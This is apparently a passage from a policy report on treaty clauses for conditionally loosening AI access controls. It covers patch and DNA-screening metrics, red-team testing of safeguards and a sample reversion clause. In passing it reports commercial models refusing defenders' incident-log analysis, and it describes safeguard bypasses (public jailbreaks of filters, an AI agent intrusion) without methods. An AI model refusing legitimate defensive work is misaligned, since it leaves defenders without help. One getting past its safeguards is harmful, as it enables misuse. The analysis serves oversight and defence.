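With Commey's baseline rates (μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95), a one-year head start succeeds about 70% of the time. With slow defenders and fast attackers (μ = 0.5 and λ = 4), it succeeds only 11% of the time, and even an unlimited head start would barely help.

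Under Commey's baseline assumptions, early access for defenders comes first, slightly ahead of open weights with safeguards, and controlled access is third. Commey also tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards came first in 44% of them, early access for defenders in 31%, controlled access in 18% and open weights with few safeguards in 7%. These percentages are not probabilities. Controlled access came first in 8% of combinations when Commey used narrower ranges for the assumptions, and in 32% with wider ranges.

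Nobody has measured the model's main inputs, including how quickly attackers and defenders find substitutes, and Commey presents the numbers as illustrations. The model also assumes that substitutes arrive independently, though a single new open model would give everyone one at once. It is also limited for judging a reversion clause because the developer commits to a policy at the start. The model includes a one-time penalty for being unable to recall weights, but it leaves out a developer that opens access, sees a safeguard fail and closes access again. It may therefore undervalue hosted access.

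A case from July 2026 supports the complaint about defenders. An AI agent had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The company's staff wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the commercial models they tried first refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open model running on their own machines, which also kept the evidence inside the company.

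Hugging Face recommended keeping the safeguards on hosted models and having a vetted model of one's own in reserve. Commey suggests that developers could also set up an emergency mode for identified incident responders, or let operators of critical systems, such as hospitals, hold a private copy. A developer could withdraw an emergency mode about as easily as ordinary hosted access. Private copies would be harder to withdraw because a holder could lose one or refuse to delete it, but the developer would still know which organizations had received them.

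These arrangements answer much of the objection, because they help defenders without giving the same model to every opportunist. But they help least where Commey's argument is strongest. The first organisations to get Mythos 5 back were American companies and agencies on a government list. A volunteer abroad who maintains software those companies depend on would have had little chance of joining them.

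## What defences could an AI downgrade depend on, and how would they be measured?

A developer can switch off a hosted model within hours, but only after someone notices that the defence it relied on has failed. Members of an AI agreement would therefore need defences they can measure, just as inspectors can check how much rat poison is in a locked store.

Some of these defences belong to the model or the service around it. A developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor what people ask and check who its customers are. Others exist in society whatever the developer does. For example, hospitals can patch their software, companies can check orders for synthetic DNA, and health agencies can look for new outbreaks in wastewater. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plans, calls the second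 group "societal readiness".

A downgrade that gives more people access to a hosted model can rely on both groups of defences, but one that permits open weights can rely only on the second, because users can remove the safeguards.

### Avoidance, defence and remedy

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) did much to develop the idea of managing AI risk through defences in society, in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They argue that controlling who can build or use a dangerous system gets harder as training gets cheaper. The computing needed to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. They therefore ask how society could reduce the harm from a given AI capability without changing who has it. Anyone considering a downgrade has to ask much the same question.

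In their framework, somebody uses a system's capability, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or more costly, defence stops the use from causing the initial harm, and remedy limits the damage afterwards.

Suppose a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick an arms manufacturer's staff into giving him access to secret designs, which he plans to sell to a foreign government. The company can avoid some attacks by making its staff's contact details hard to find. It can defend itself by training staff to spot such emails and by requiring a colleague's approval before anyone opens sensitive files. It can also keep some false designs among the real ones as a remedy, so that the buyer can't trust the designs it gets. Screening DNA orders is likewise avoidance, patching software is defence, and detecting an outbreak early is mostly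 remedy.

Bernardi and colleagues want governments to measure whether such defences work, but they don't say how. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) propose indicators for a whole country, including how quickly organisations adopt patches and whether companies screen DNA orders. Their trial in Australia produced limited results. Only 15% of government bodies met the required cybersecurity practices in 2024, while 70% of businesses said they took preventive measures. Nobody had defined an adequate score, so it was hard to tell whether Australia was prepared.

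A reversion clause avoids part of this difficulty, because members can compare a country with its own record on the day of the downgrade. They can tell that patching has slowed without agreeing on the ideal speed. But they would still have to decide whether that record was good enough to justify the downgrade.

Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, adapt the same framework to companies that deploy AI agents, and try it on Microsoft's public documents. They warn that "resilience" could become a buzzword that passes responsibility to the people downstream. A conditional downgrade could easily do this. The threat of reversion would give the developer a reason to care about hospital software, but hospitals would have to patch faster to keep the developer's larger market open, without any share of the revenue to fund the work.

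The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, finds a funding gap for this sort of work. It also finds limited evidence that resilience measures work, and many have had no systematic evaluation. A country could therefore meet a target for training or equipment and be hardly any safer. This is another reason to base conditions on results, such as how many flaws remain unfixed.

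### Finke's tests for a good condition

Finke, whose proposal for a cap on training compute came up earlier, suggests four tests for any condition that would raise the cap:

- Accuracy: whether the condition reflects the real level of risk, even when companies try to meet it without making anything safer.
- Verifiability: whether everyone can agree that it has been met, on evidence they all trust.
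- Preservation of sovereignty: whether a state keeps a plausible way out if its view of the risks changes.
- Precedent: whether earlier treaties have used something similar successfully.

Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, when that fear led them to accept international inspections. Less frightened governments would presumably care more about sovereignty and less about accuracy.

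| Condition for loosening | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None in the agreement | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
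| Conditions specified later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

These ratings are one researcher's judgement, and some are debatable. For example, the absence of incidents gets "medium" for accuracy, although Finke says it is far from clear that a lack of incidents would show unrestricted development to be safe. "Preparedness", which covers safety research and defences in society, is the only condition rated high for accuracy, but nobody has yet specified how much is enough.

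Finke therefore recommends leaving the specification until later. The limits would apply for five years while a new organisation worked out conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social change. If the members couldn't agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could withdraw with four months' notice after extraordinary events.

This is modelled on the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed its members to research and left binding restrictions to the Montreal Protocol two years later. AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thins, so Finke would impose the restrictions at once and postpone only the conditions for lifting them. Members would have to agree, which is meant to keep the conditions from being too lax or too strict. The four months are based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, because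 signatories would want time to respond if an outsider started building one. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

Finke says the agreement "should end after 5 years" and that an extension needs the members' consent, so the limits presumably lapse if members agree on nothing. A government that wanted unrestricted development could therefore reject every proposed condition and wait. Keeping the limits in force until members approve a condition would remove that incentive, but a government that wanted permanent limits could then keep them by rejecting every condition.

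Finke proposes no clause to restore the limits. The closest thing is a remark that signatories could continue to impose restrictions "as needed" on a global AI project, which would have to work out when to start and end them. Reversion would then be discretionary, and Finke leaves out most of the details.

### Time to patch critical flaws

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) catalogues software flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. A treaty could measure how quickly organisations fix these flaws. The telecoms company Verizon publishes such figures each year, based partly on data from the security company Qualys. Qualys has contributed more than a billion anonymised records over four annual reports, according to *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026).

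The median time to fully patch a listed flaw rose from 32 days to 43, and organisations fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, CyberScoop reported. Verizon, which studied more than 13,000 organisations, blamed the number of flaws, writing that there is often "not enough time for patching all of them", according to Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026).

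The median fix time would be a bad condition by itself. If organisations fully fixed only a quarter of the flaws, the median presumably describes only that quarter. Suppose a hospital has ten flaws and fixes three of them, after 10, 40 and 60 days. Its median is 40 days. If it had left the 60-day flaw unfixed, its median would have been 25 days, and it would have looked better for doing less. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* gives the 43 days as a mean, not a median, and a treaty would have to avoid that confusion. A few machines left untouched for a year can add weeks to the mean without changing the median.

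A better measure is the share of listed flaws that organisations fix within a set time, such as 14 days, because it counts unfixed flaws as failures. The members might require 80% for the downgrade and restore controls below 70%, measured at power companies, hospitals and other critical operators. These numbers are only illustrations, but few countries seem likely to qualify soon, because today's share is 26% even without a 14-day limit.

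An operator could still improve its score by not scanning its oldest machines, so auditors would need their own list of what it owns. The catalogue belongs to the US government, which could delay listing a flaw when the count looked bad, and other members might not want a US agency to decide which flaws count. The true figures may also be worse, because organisations that supply data to a security company probably take more care than those that don't.

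### Screening of DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with lists of dangerous pathogens. According to Shah and colleagues, current systems flag near matches that people then have to review, and US guidance recommends that companies check whether the customer is a legitimate scientist. The obvious measure is the share of orders that get both checks, taken from the suppliers' own records.

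Those records would first have to exist in a form that inspectors could add up. Gandhi and colleagues include screening among their indicators, but they give no percentage for Australia. They report only that, according to a 2021 index, the country did not require DNA to be screened before sale. Companies may screen without a legal duty, or ignore one, so we can't infer from this what share of orders they check. The members would probably need to collect figures for a year or two before choosing a level.

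Even a high share of screened orders can be misleading, because this kind of defence depends much more on the weakest supplier than on the average one. Suppose that suppliers screen 95% of orders and catch 90% of the dangerous ones they screen. If dangerous orders were spread evenly, suppliers would catch about 86% of them. But someone who knows which supplier doesn't screen will order there, and nobody will catch that order.

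The condition should therefore have two parts. The first is that every supplier in the member countries screens its orders. The controls would return if a supplier didn't and its government failed to stop it within, say, a month. The second is that the screening works, which inspectors can check by placing harmless test orders designed to set off an alarm. If suppliers stop all of 59 randomly placed test orders, the members can be 95% confident that suppliers stop at least 95% of such orders. A country might fail if the estimated share of test orders stopped fell below 90%.

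A supplier could game the first part by running the software and ignoring what it flags, or by loosening the matching criteria so that it flags very little. Test orders would expose both, unless the supplier learned to recognise the orders, so inspectors should buy through ordinary laboratories. Suppliers in countries outside the agreement are harder to deal with, and customers could still order from them even if domestic suppliers scored perfectly.

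### Resistance to expert testing

The natural way to test a model's safeguards is red-teaming, which means paying skilled people to try to get past them. The measure could be how many hours a tester needs to get the model to answer most of a fixed set of harmful requests. The developer, a government institute or independent testers would supply the data.

A 2025 experiment that Finke describes, *Constitutional Classifiers*, shows how much a defence's measured strength depends on who tests it. Paid testers spent a total of 3,000 hours attacking a system protected by filters. They often got some harmful output, but no one got it in all ten test cases. The developers then opened the test to the public, and within five days several people had bypassed the filters in every case. The bypass that led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5 also came to light within days of the model's release.

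*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) suggests several precautions against results that make safeguards look stronger than they are. Testers should be better at the work than the amateurs they stand in for, and have at least as much time and resources. The developer should pay them large sums for success, and they should own no shares in it. The developer should not train the safeguards on the testers' questions, except through the routine fixes it would also make for real users. A treaty would add the precaution that the developer doesn't choose the testers, since it hopes to keep its downgrade.

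Testers and competitors can also distort the results. A tester who finds a serious weakness might hide it to sell elsewhere or save it for the next round of payments. A competitor might instead fund a huge search for weaknesses just before the deadline. The members could fix the budget for the official test and treat outside discoveries as a reason to run it again.

Testing alone can't settle how many hours should count as failure. A hundred sounds like a lot for a bored teenager but very little for someone who has planned an attack for a year. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that methods for turning test results into a clear decision about release are underdeveloped.

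### From test results to a risk estimate

Clymer and colleagues offer one way to measure such defences using a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In their hypothetical example, a developer has a model that could help amateurs cause large-scale harm, and wants to argue that its safeguards keep the added risk below a threshold.

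The testers' results first give a curve showing how long it takes to get a given number of harmful requests answered. Account bans go into the curve as extra time, which a separate group of testers estimates by trying to open new accounts. Experts then estimate how many people a year will attempt the harm, how long they will keep trying, how likely they are to succeed after a given time, and how much damage a success would do. If *a* is the number of attempts and *D* the damage from each success, then

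added risk = *a* × *D* × (average chance of success with the safeguarded model − average chance with no model)

The calculation subtracts time spent evading safeguards from the total time spent on an attempt. Someone who spends four months of a six-month attempt evading safeguards gets only as far as an unhindered user would in two months.

Suppose twenty people a year make an attempt, and ten give up after two months and ten after six. These figures are invented, but the arithmetic follows the model.

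| Situation | Chance of success in 2 months | Chance of success in 6 months | Expected successes a year | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.1% | 1% | 0.11 | None |
| Model without safeguards | 2% | 10% | 1.20 | 1.09 |
| Evasion takes two thirds of the time | 0.3% | 2% | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Evasion takes half of the time | 0.8% | 4% | 0.48 | 0.37 |

If the members will accept 0.2 extra successes a year, the safeguards pass when evasion takes two thirds of an attacker's time and fail when it takes half. The members can therefore set the failing level by working back from the risk they will accept to the number of hours. In this example, a fairly modest weakening of the safeguards triples the added risk because the more persistent attackers get much further.

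Societal defences can be included in the same calculation. Clymer and colleagues treat them as lowering either the damage from a successful attempt or the chance of one. If early detection of outbreaks halved *D*, the safeguards could be somewhat weaker for the same risk. But the members should be careful about such trades, because a failure of outbreak detection would then double the expected damage even if the model had not changed.

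The safety case also depends on response time. In a simulation, Clymer and colleagues suppose that someone finds a method that defeats all the safeguards. The risk rises gradually because attackers still need months to finish their work. With the example's settings, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold. The developer has promised to repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month of noticing a problem, so it acts in time.

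A treaty could easily respond too slowly. Quarterly tests find a failure after a month and a half on average, and taking another month to respond brings the total to two and a half months, just inside the limit. But a failure that began the day after a test would last four months. Clymer and colleagues recommend continuous testing, perhaps by rewarding anyone who reports a weakness. They also admit that their argument doesn't work for harms that someone could cause within days.

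They call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, which come largely from experts' estimates. If an expert estimates forty attempts a year instead of twenty, the result doubles. Governments would argue about these estimates at least as much as about the safeguards, but they would be arguing about specific numbers, most of which they could settle before the downgrade.

### When a defence stays the same and the attacks improve

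The most important objection to all these conditions is that a defence can stay as strong as it was and still become inadequate. Suppose a new version of the model is twice as helpful to attackers, but evading its safeguards still takes two thirds of their time. Inspectors would report that the safeguards were as strong as before. Yet the chances of success in the table's third row would rise to 0.6% and 4%, making 0.46 expected successes a year. The model would add 0.35 of these, nearly three times as many as before.

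Something similar may already be happening with patches. According to the Center for Internet Security, the median organisation faced roughly 50% more critical flaws than a year earlier. If an organisation fixed 38% of 100 flaws last year and 26% of 150 this year, it fixed 38 and then 39. The comparison is rough because it combines a median with an overall share, but it suggests that organisations are patching about as much as before and still falling behind.

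Attackers can also now compromise systems within hours rather than months, according to ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026). Its headline links AI to 31% of recent breaches, but Insurance Journal reports that figure as the share involving any exploited software flaw. According to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*, Verizon's researchers think the rise in exploitation so far is explained better by slow patching than by AI, though they expect new models to make it worse.

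A fixed limit on patching time works badly because it doesn't account for how quickly attackers can exploit a new flaw. Suppose the treaty restores controls when the median time to patch exceeds 30 days. If patching takes 32 days and attackers need 60, the controls return even though defenders finish four weeks ahead. If patching time falls to 20 days but attackers need only one, the downgrade continues even though attackers can exploit the flaw for 19 days before it is patched.

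The best reply is to make the condition a comparison. The clause could require critical operators to patch before testers with the best available model can produce a working attack, rather than within a fixed period such as 30 days. For model safeguards, it could limit the added risk and require a new calculation whenever the developer releases a stronger version. Members would then not have to renegotiate the number each time AI improved, but they would have to repeat the tests often. If open models catch up with closed ones in four to seven months, as recent estimates for cyber tasks suggest, a yearly test could be out of date for half the year.

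A comparison has its own drawbacks. Attack capability is hard to measure because a model's score depends on how much effort the testers put in, and a government could get the result it wanted by hiring testers who make little effort. A country could also lose its downgrade because a foreign laboratory released a better model, even if its hospitals had patched their systems well. This would be unfair to the country, which did nothing wrong, but its public would still be exposed to attack.

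Reversion also does little good once attackers can get most of what they need from a freely available model outside the agreement. In the formula, the chance of success "with no model" has gone up, so the model under the agreement adds less. A clause based on total risk would restore the controls, while one based on added risk might not. Added risk seems the better trigger for reversion, since it is the only part that reversion can remove. But a rise in total risk should still trigger another response, such as emergency spending on patches, because the added-risk clause could be satisfied only because the risk from other sources had grown so large.

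AI progress can also favour defenders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that the same systems can strengthen cybersecurity and biosecurity as well as attacks on them. Bernardi and colleagues hope that defenders who use the best models early to find and fix flaws will stay ahead of most attackers, who have weaker models. If they do, a comparison of defences with attacks would show it, and the members could loosen controls further than any fixed number would have allowed.

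### What quiet years prove

A much simpler condition would be to keep the downgrade as long as nothing terrible happened. A government under pressure from its AI companies would probably like this condition very much, since meeting it would take no effort or expense until a disaster happened.

Rare disasters give little warning, and Finke calls an absence of incidents "weak evidence". If the risk of a catastrophe is 10% a year, there is still a 59% chance of five years without one (0.9⁵). If the members start out thinking that a yearly risk of 10% and one of 1% are equally likely, then after five quiet years they should still give the higher figure a 38% chance. The evidence is weaker still if the quiet years came before a loosening, because fewer people had the capability then.

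The best argument for counting incidents is that small ones are common enough to be informative. Finke cites a count of 370 AI-related incidents in 2025, of which 211 involved malicious actors. If the number involving malicious actors doubled after a downgrade, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, though better reporting or wider use of AI might explain some of the increase. Near misses are useful too, such as a dangerous DNA order that a supplier stopped only on manual review.

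A serious incident should therefore be able to start a suspension or a new round of tests, but a quiet year shouldn't excuse a country from testing its defences. Someone who wants the controls back might still cause an incident on purpose, a danger Finke also raises. Investigators would need to check whether the attack got through a defence that the downgrade relied on. If it did, the defence has failed, and the attacker's political motive doesn't much matter.

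## How could a conditional downgrade be written into an AI treaty?

No AI treaty with a schedule of capabilities is in force. Governments have agreed to principles and voluntary commitments, while researchers have drafted treaties that go much further. Most of these drafts limit how much computing a developer may use to train a model, as a rough measure of what the model can do. They measure computing in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

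*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, an early draft by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil (2023), would impose a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), they wanted a threshold of 10²¹ FLOP, reviewed at a meeting in Geneva at least once a year. Other proposals put the threshold as high as 10²⁵ FLOP, ten thousand times as much. The drafters generally expect members to change the threshold later, so the rules for changing it matter at least as much as its initial value.

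### Who may move the limits

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt work on superintelligence, has drafted a full treaty with commentary. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²² FLOP. An Executive Council, with only the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement, and a technical body under a Director-General would run it. The Council would decide by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions, so neither country could loosen or tighten the limits against the other's wishes.

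Tightening has one advantage over loosening, which is that the Director-General can change the thresholds or the boundaries of restricted research immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. For example, if someone discovers a much more efficient way to train models, the Director-General could cut the limit from 10²⁴ to 10²³. If either China or the United States withholds its approval for thirty days, the limit returns to 10²⁴. The Iran clause had the opposite default, since it required a vote to keep the relief in place rather than the restriction.

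The consensus rule protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them, as Scher and colleagues argue, but the limits can also loosen without anyone changing them. They cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability has been falling threefold each year. At that rate, two years from now a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today, which is more than twice what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used. The agreement would ban research that produces such gains, and the technical body would test permitted models to see whether the limits should come down, but either power could refuse to lower them even if the test results supported it.

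*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related draft on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book about superintelligence, spreads the decision among more countries. Its Executive Council has fifteen members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and none has a veto. The Director-General has the same thirty-day emergency power, but a simple majority of those voting can then keep the change. If only the quorum of ten attends and all ten vote, six votes are enough. A simple majority can also raise the thresholds if the Director-General proposes it, so outside emergencies, loosening is as hard as tightening.

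Oddly, exempting a particular activity, such as medical AI, takes more votes (ten, or two-thirds of the Council) than raising the threshold for everyone (eight at most). A government that wanted the exemption might therefore find it easier to get the general increase.

The annotated treaty's rules on research are its closest equivalent to a control schedule. A division of the new agency would class restricted research as either "controlled", which scientists may do under monitoring, or "banned". It could move a topic between the classes as conditions change, through the same process as for the thresholds. But the draft sets no conditions that must continue to hold after a topic moves to "controlled", and moving it back to "banned" would stop only new work.

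A reversion clause would be hard to add to this treaty later. An amendment passes only if every party accepts it or, when the Council recommends it, if no party rejects it within 90 days, so any government that had come to like the looser rules could block it. The clause therefore has to be in the treaty before anybody benefits from a downgrade.

### What the drafts leave open

Scher and colleagues suggest conditions that might justify lifting the restrictions, including years of success in making AI systems safe, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored development project. These are all suspensive conditions, and they appear in the discussion, not in the articles. Suppose the Council raised the limit to 10²⁵ because controls on misuse looked strong, and those controls then failed. Somebody would have to propose lowering the limit again and both members would have to agree, which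 is the weakest form of discretionary reversion.

The members would also have to decide what to do about models that companies had trained in the meantime. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using models that predate the agreement, partly because many of their weights are already public, and would restrict only further training of them. They don't discuss models trained under a limit that the members later lowered. If people could keep using those models, lowering the limit would prevent larger successors but wouldn't remove the models that caused the alarm.

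In both drafts, the technical body (an agency in the annotated version) can quickly pause a training run, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring shows worrying capabilities. In Scher and colleagues' version, the American or Chinese government could presumably veto a pause on its own company's run. The pause lasts until the body considers the runs safe, but neither draft sets a test or deadline for ending it. By contrast, a state that attacks a data centre to prevent superintelligence must publish the conditions under which it will stop.

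The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues propose, instead makes the restriction conditional. Developers could train large models by default, but government AI safety institutes would set a computing threshold and examine models above it during development. If they found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, member states would have to make sure that its developer paused work. The Existential Risk Observatory, where two of the three authors work, describes loss of control over AI as one such risk.

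The recommendations contain no rule for ending the pause. Presumably it would end when the institutes no longer found the risk unacceptable, but nobody has to retest the model by a set date. The recommendations also lack a voting rule for when the British institute wants a pause and the American one doesn't. Such disagreements seem likely, because an institute may get full access only to models developed in its own country.

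The proposal also leaves the burden of proof unclear. Scholefield and colleagues say that the institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but the pause follows only if the institutes determine that it does. If an institute is unsure, the first standard would suggest a pause and the second would not. Institutes will probably be unsure often, since, as Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge, current tests cannot certify that a model is safe.

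### An illustrative clause

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do instead of how much computing is used to train them, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Finke also considers capability limits, but worries that nobody has defined capability levels that developers couldn't game. Access to a finished model is easier to regulate because testers can try the model out.

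Suppose forty states have a treaty with a two-level schedule of AI capabilities. One entry is hosted access to a model that can find and exploit software flaws. At Level 1, a developer may give access only to approved defenders, such as hospital security teams and the volunteers who maintain widely used software. At Level 2, it may sell access to any customer whose identity it has checked. The members are willing to move the entry to Level 2 under the following illustrative clause, in which all the numbers are invented.

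1. Scope: Developers may sell access to a model on their own servers. They may not publish its weights or give any customer a copy.
2. Conditions for Level 2: Official testers with 500 hours get past the model's safeguards on no more than 2 of 100 test tasks. Critical operators in member states patch at least 80% of listed flaws before testers using the best available model can build a working attack. The developer shows in a drill that it can cut off every Level 2 customer within 24 hours.
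3. Conditions for staying there: The monitor repeats the safeguard test every month and the patching test every quarter. A condition fails if testers get past the safeguards on more than 5 tasks, if the patching figure drops below 70%, or if the developer or its government prevents a test.
4. Monitor: Before any model moves to Level 2, the members appoint the monitor's head and deputies and pay two years' budget into a reserve. If the head's post falls vacant, a deputy fills it until the members agree on a successor. The monitor stays in existence as long as the clause does.
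5. Suspension: When the monitor announces a failure, the developer cuts off Level 2 customers within 24 hours. Anyone may send the monitor a way round the safeguards, which counts as a failed test if the monitor can reproduce it on more than 5 tasks. Approved defenders keep their access.
6. Confirmation: A second team from a different institution, drawn by lot, repeats the test within 30 days. If the model or the operators pass, Level 2 access returns the next day. If they fail again, or the developer or its government prevents the second test, Level 1 controls return. If the team misses the deadline for any other reason, the suspension ends.
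7. Vote: The members may restore Level 2 with 27 votes. If they hold no vote, or fewer than 27 members vote in favour, Level 1 controls stay.
8. What returns: A safeguard failure returns only that model to Level 1, while a patching failure returns every model under the entry. The developer must tell software makers about the flaws its Level 2 customers found. Other members must stop their companies from buying access that breaches the clause.
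9. Way back: A model returns to Level 2 after meeting the conditions in paragraph 2 in two successive tests at least 30 days apart. After a second failure within three years, its developer must also wait a year.

The suspension takes effect automatically, so no government has to accuse another. It also starts before the second test, because a short interruption is expected to do less harm than a month of real attacks. Paragraph 7 makes the stricter controls the default after confirmation, so 14 members can't keep the market open by blocking a vote.

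Scholefield and colleagues report the researcher Righetti's point that a model that fails a test of dangerous abilities is probably safe, but one that passes may still be harmless in practice. Righetti recommends starting from the results that would persuade policymakers and the public, then designing the test to look for them. The test tasks should therefore require working attacks on realistic copies of hospital or power company networks, since few governments would close a market because a model answered questions about hacking correctly.

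### A real failure

On 1 March, the monthly testers get past a model's safeguards on 14 of the 100 tasks, using a trick posted online on 20 February. The developer cuts off its Level 2 customers the next day. On 19 March, a second team gets past the safeguards on 12 tasks, and the model goes back to Level 1. Fifteen members vote to restore Level 2, well short of the 27 needed. The developer trains a better filter, passes tests on 10 April and 10 May, and reopens sales on 11 May, ten weeks after it stopped them.

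Attackers had ten days to use the bypass before the suspension. They keep any flaws they found and can exploit some of them before software makers react to the developer's warnings. More frequent tests would shorten this ten-day period. So would a reward for reporting a bypass, since at least one person knew of this one on 20 February.

### A false alarm

In another month, the testers get past the safeguards on 9 tasks. The developer cuts off ordinary customers' access, then discovers that it had given the testers' account the permissions meant for approved defenders, which turn off some of the filters. The second team buys access as an ordinary customer would and gets past the safeguards on only 1 task. Sales resume on the eighth day without a vote.

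If each monthly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a developer with sound safeguards will have one about every 20 months. If each false alarm stops sales for a week, the developer will lose a little over 1% of its sales. If the second test is independent and has the same error rate, the model will wrongly fail both about once in 33 years. Most customers can tolerate these interruptions. The harm would be much greater if the clause also cut off approved defenders, as the American order against Claude Fable 5 did in June 2026 when it cut off every user.

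### A great power refuses

Now suppose the developer's home government is a great power. It denies that anything is wrong, calls the testers spies and blocks their accounts. It stops paying its share of the monitor's budget and persuades 13 other members to join it in opposing any successor when the current head's term ends.

Under the clause, most of this achieves nothing. A blocked test counts as a failure, so blocking the first test starts the suspension and blocking the second brings back Level 1. A deputy takes over the monitor, and the reserve pays the staff for two years. The great power has only 14 of the 27 votes it needs to lift the controls. In Scher and colleagues' draft, by contrast, the Council decides by consensus, so a finding that China or the United States had broken the agreement would presumably need that country's own consent.

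But a great power's government can still tell its developer to keep selling the model. Other members can stop their own companies from buying it, and perhaps restrict the supply of chips, but customers inside the great power and in countries outside the treaty will continue to use it. Finke assumes that material penalties would do little to bind great powers, which would comply mainly to protect their reputations. He also mentions proposals under which signatories would hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and could switch it off, but nobody has built such a system. Without one, the clause can settle whether the controls have legally returned and keep a monitor in place to report violations, but it can't stop them.

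### Which earlier problems the terms address

Most of the terms respond to something that went wrong, or nearly did, under another regime.

| Term in the clause | Earlier problem |
|---|---|
| Members appoint and fund the monitor in advance | Russia and China kept the panel on Iran sanctions empty for a year |
| Anyone may submit evidence, and the monitor checks it | In 2020, governments disputed whether the United States could still use the Iran clause |
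| A blocked test counts as a failure | A government could otherwise avoid reversion by keeping inspectors out |
| Numbers define failure | CITES can halt ivory sales over harm to other elephants only if the harm is "proven" |
| Stricter controls stay unless 27 members vote to lift them | CITES needs a two-thirds vote to return a population to Appendix I |
| Fixed tests for returning to Level 2 | The protocol for countries with little nuclear material has no way back |

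Funding the monitor in advance may be the most useful of these terms, but both drafts are weak on it. Under Scher and colleagues' agreement, the Council members fund the budget and adopt it by consensus, so either member could leave the technical body without money. The annotated treaty charges all parties on a scale based on UN contributions, which makes funding less dependent on any one party. Neither draft provides a reserve. With a two-year reserve, a government would have to keep up a budget dispute for two years before the monitor ran out of money.

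### Reasons to leave such a clause out

A single state could abuse the trigger, as any participant could under the Iran clause. A false accusation wouldn't work, because the monitor must reproduce the problem before suspending access. But a government could discover a real bypass, keep it secret, and report it on the day a foreign rival launches a product, and the monitor would have to suspend access. Rewards for early reports would make this tactic riskier, since someone else might report the bypass first.

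The clause also gives the monitor a lot of power. Whoever controls its head can use a dishonest test to shut down a valuable product for up to a month. Drawing the second team by lot from other institutions makes it harder to extend the shutdown, though a government with friends in many of those institutions might still be able to.

States may refuse the monitoring altogether. A commenter on the Existential Risk Observatory's summary points out that the large AI powers see each other as strategic competitors and had recently become less willing to bind themselves. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist. Their draft requires extensive access, including to all the code and data for any training run above 10²² FLOP, although inspectors may not remove data or storage devices from the building.

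Monthly safeguard tests are less intrusive, because testers can buy access like any other customer and never enter a data centre. But they need to know that they are testing the same model as everyone else, because a developer could secretly give suspected testers a safer version. Checking that the weights are secure is much harder from outside. A government might accept the tests but refuse the security inspections. Members should then be far more reluctant to move the model to Level 2, since restoring the controls wouldn't recover stolen weights.

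The promise of reversion may also encourage members to loosen controls too early. A minister who would reject a permanent downgrade may approve a conditional one because "we can always take it back". In the earlier example, the downgrade brings a benefit of 10, and a failure does harm of 15 if the developer withdraws access in time and 100 if it doesn't. Members who are sure that reversion will work should accept a 40% chance of failure, because the expected value is 10 − 0.40 × 15 = +4. If reversion actually works only half the time, the average harm from a failure is 57.5 and the expected value is 10 − 0.40 × 57.5 = −13.

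The drill in paragraph 2 helps a little because it shows whether the developer can cut off its customers, but it doesn't show whether a government will allow that in a crisis. Members should therefore assume that reversion will sometimes fail, and reject any downgrade that is worthwhile only if it never does. Scher and colleagues would probably go further. They favour conservative limits because nobody can reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear, and they want to stop before anyone trains a dangerous system. That argument is very strong against a clause that lets developers train larger models, since lowering the limit later doesn't remove the models they have already trained, but it is weaker against hosted access to a model that already exists.

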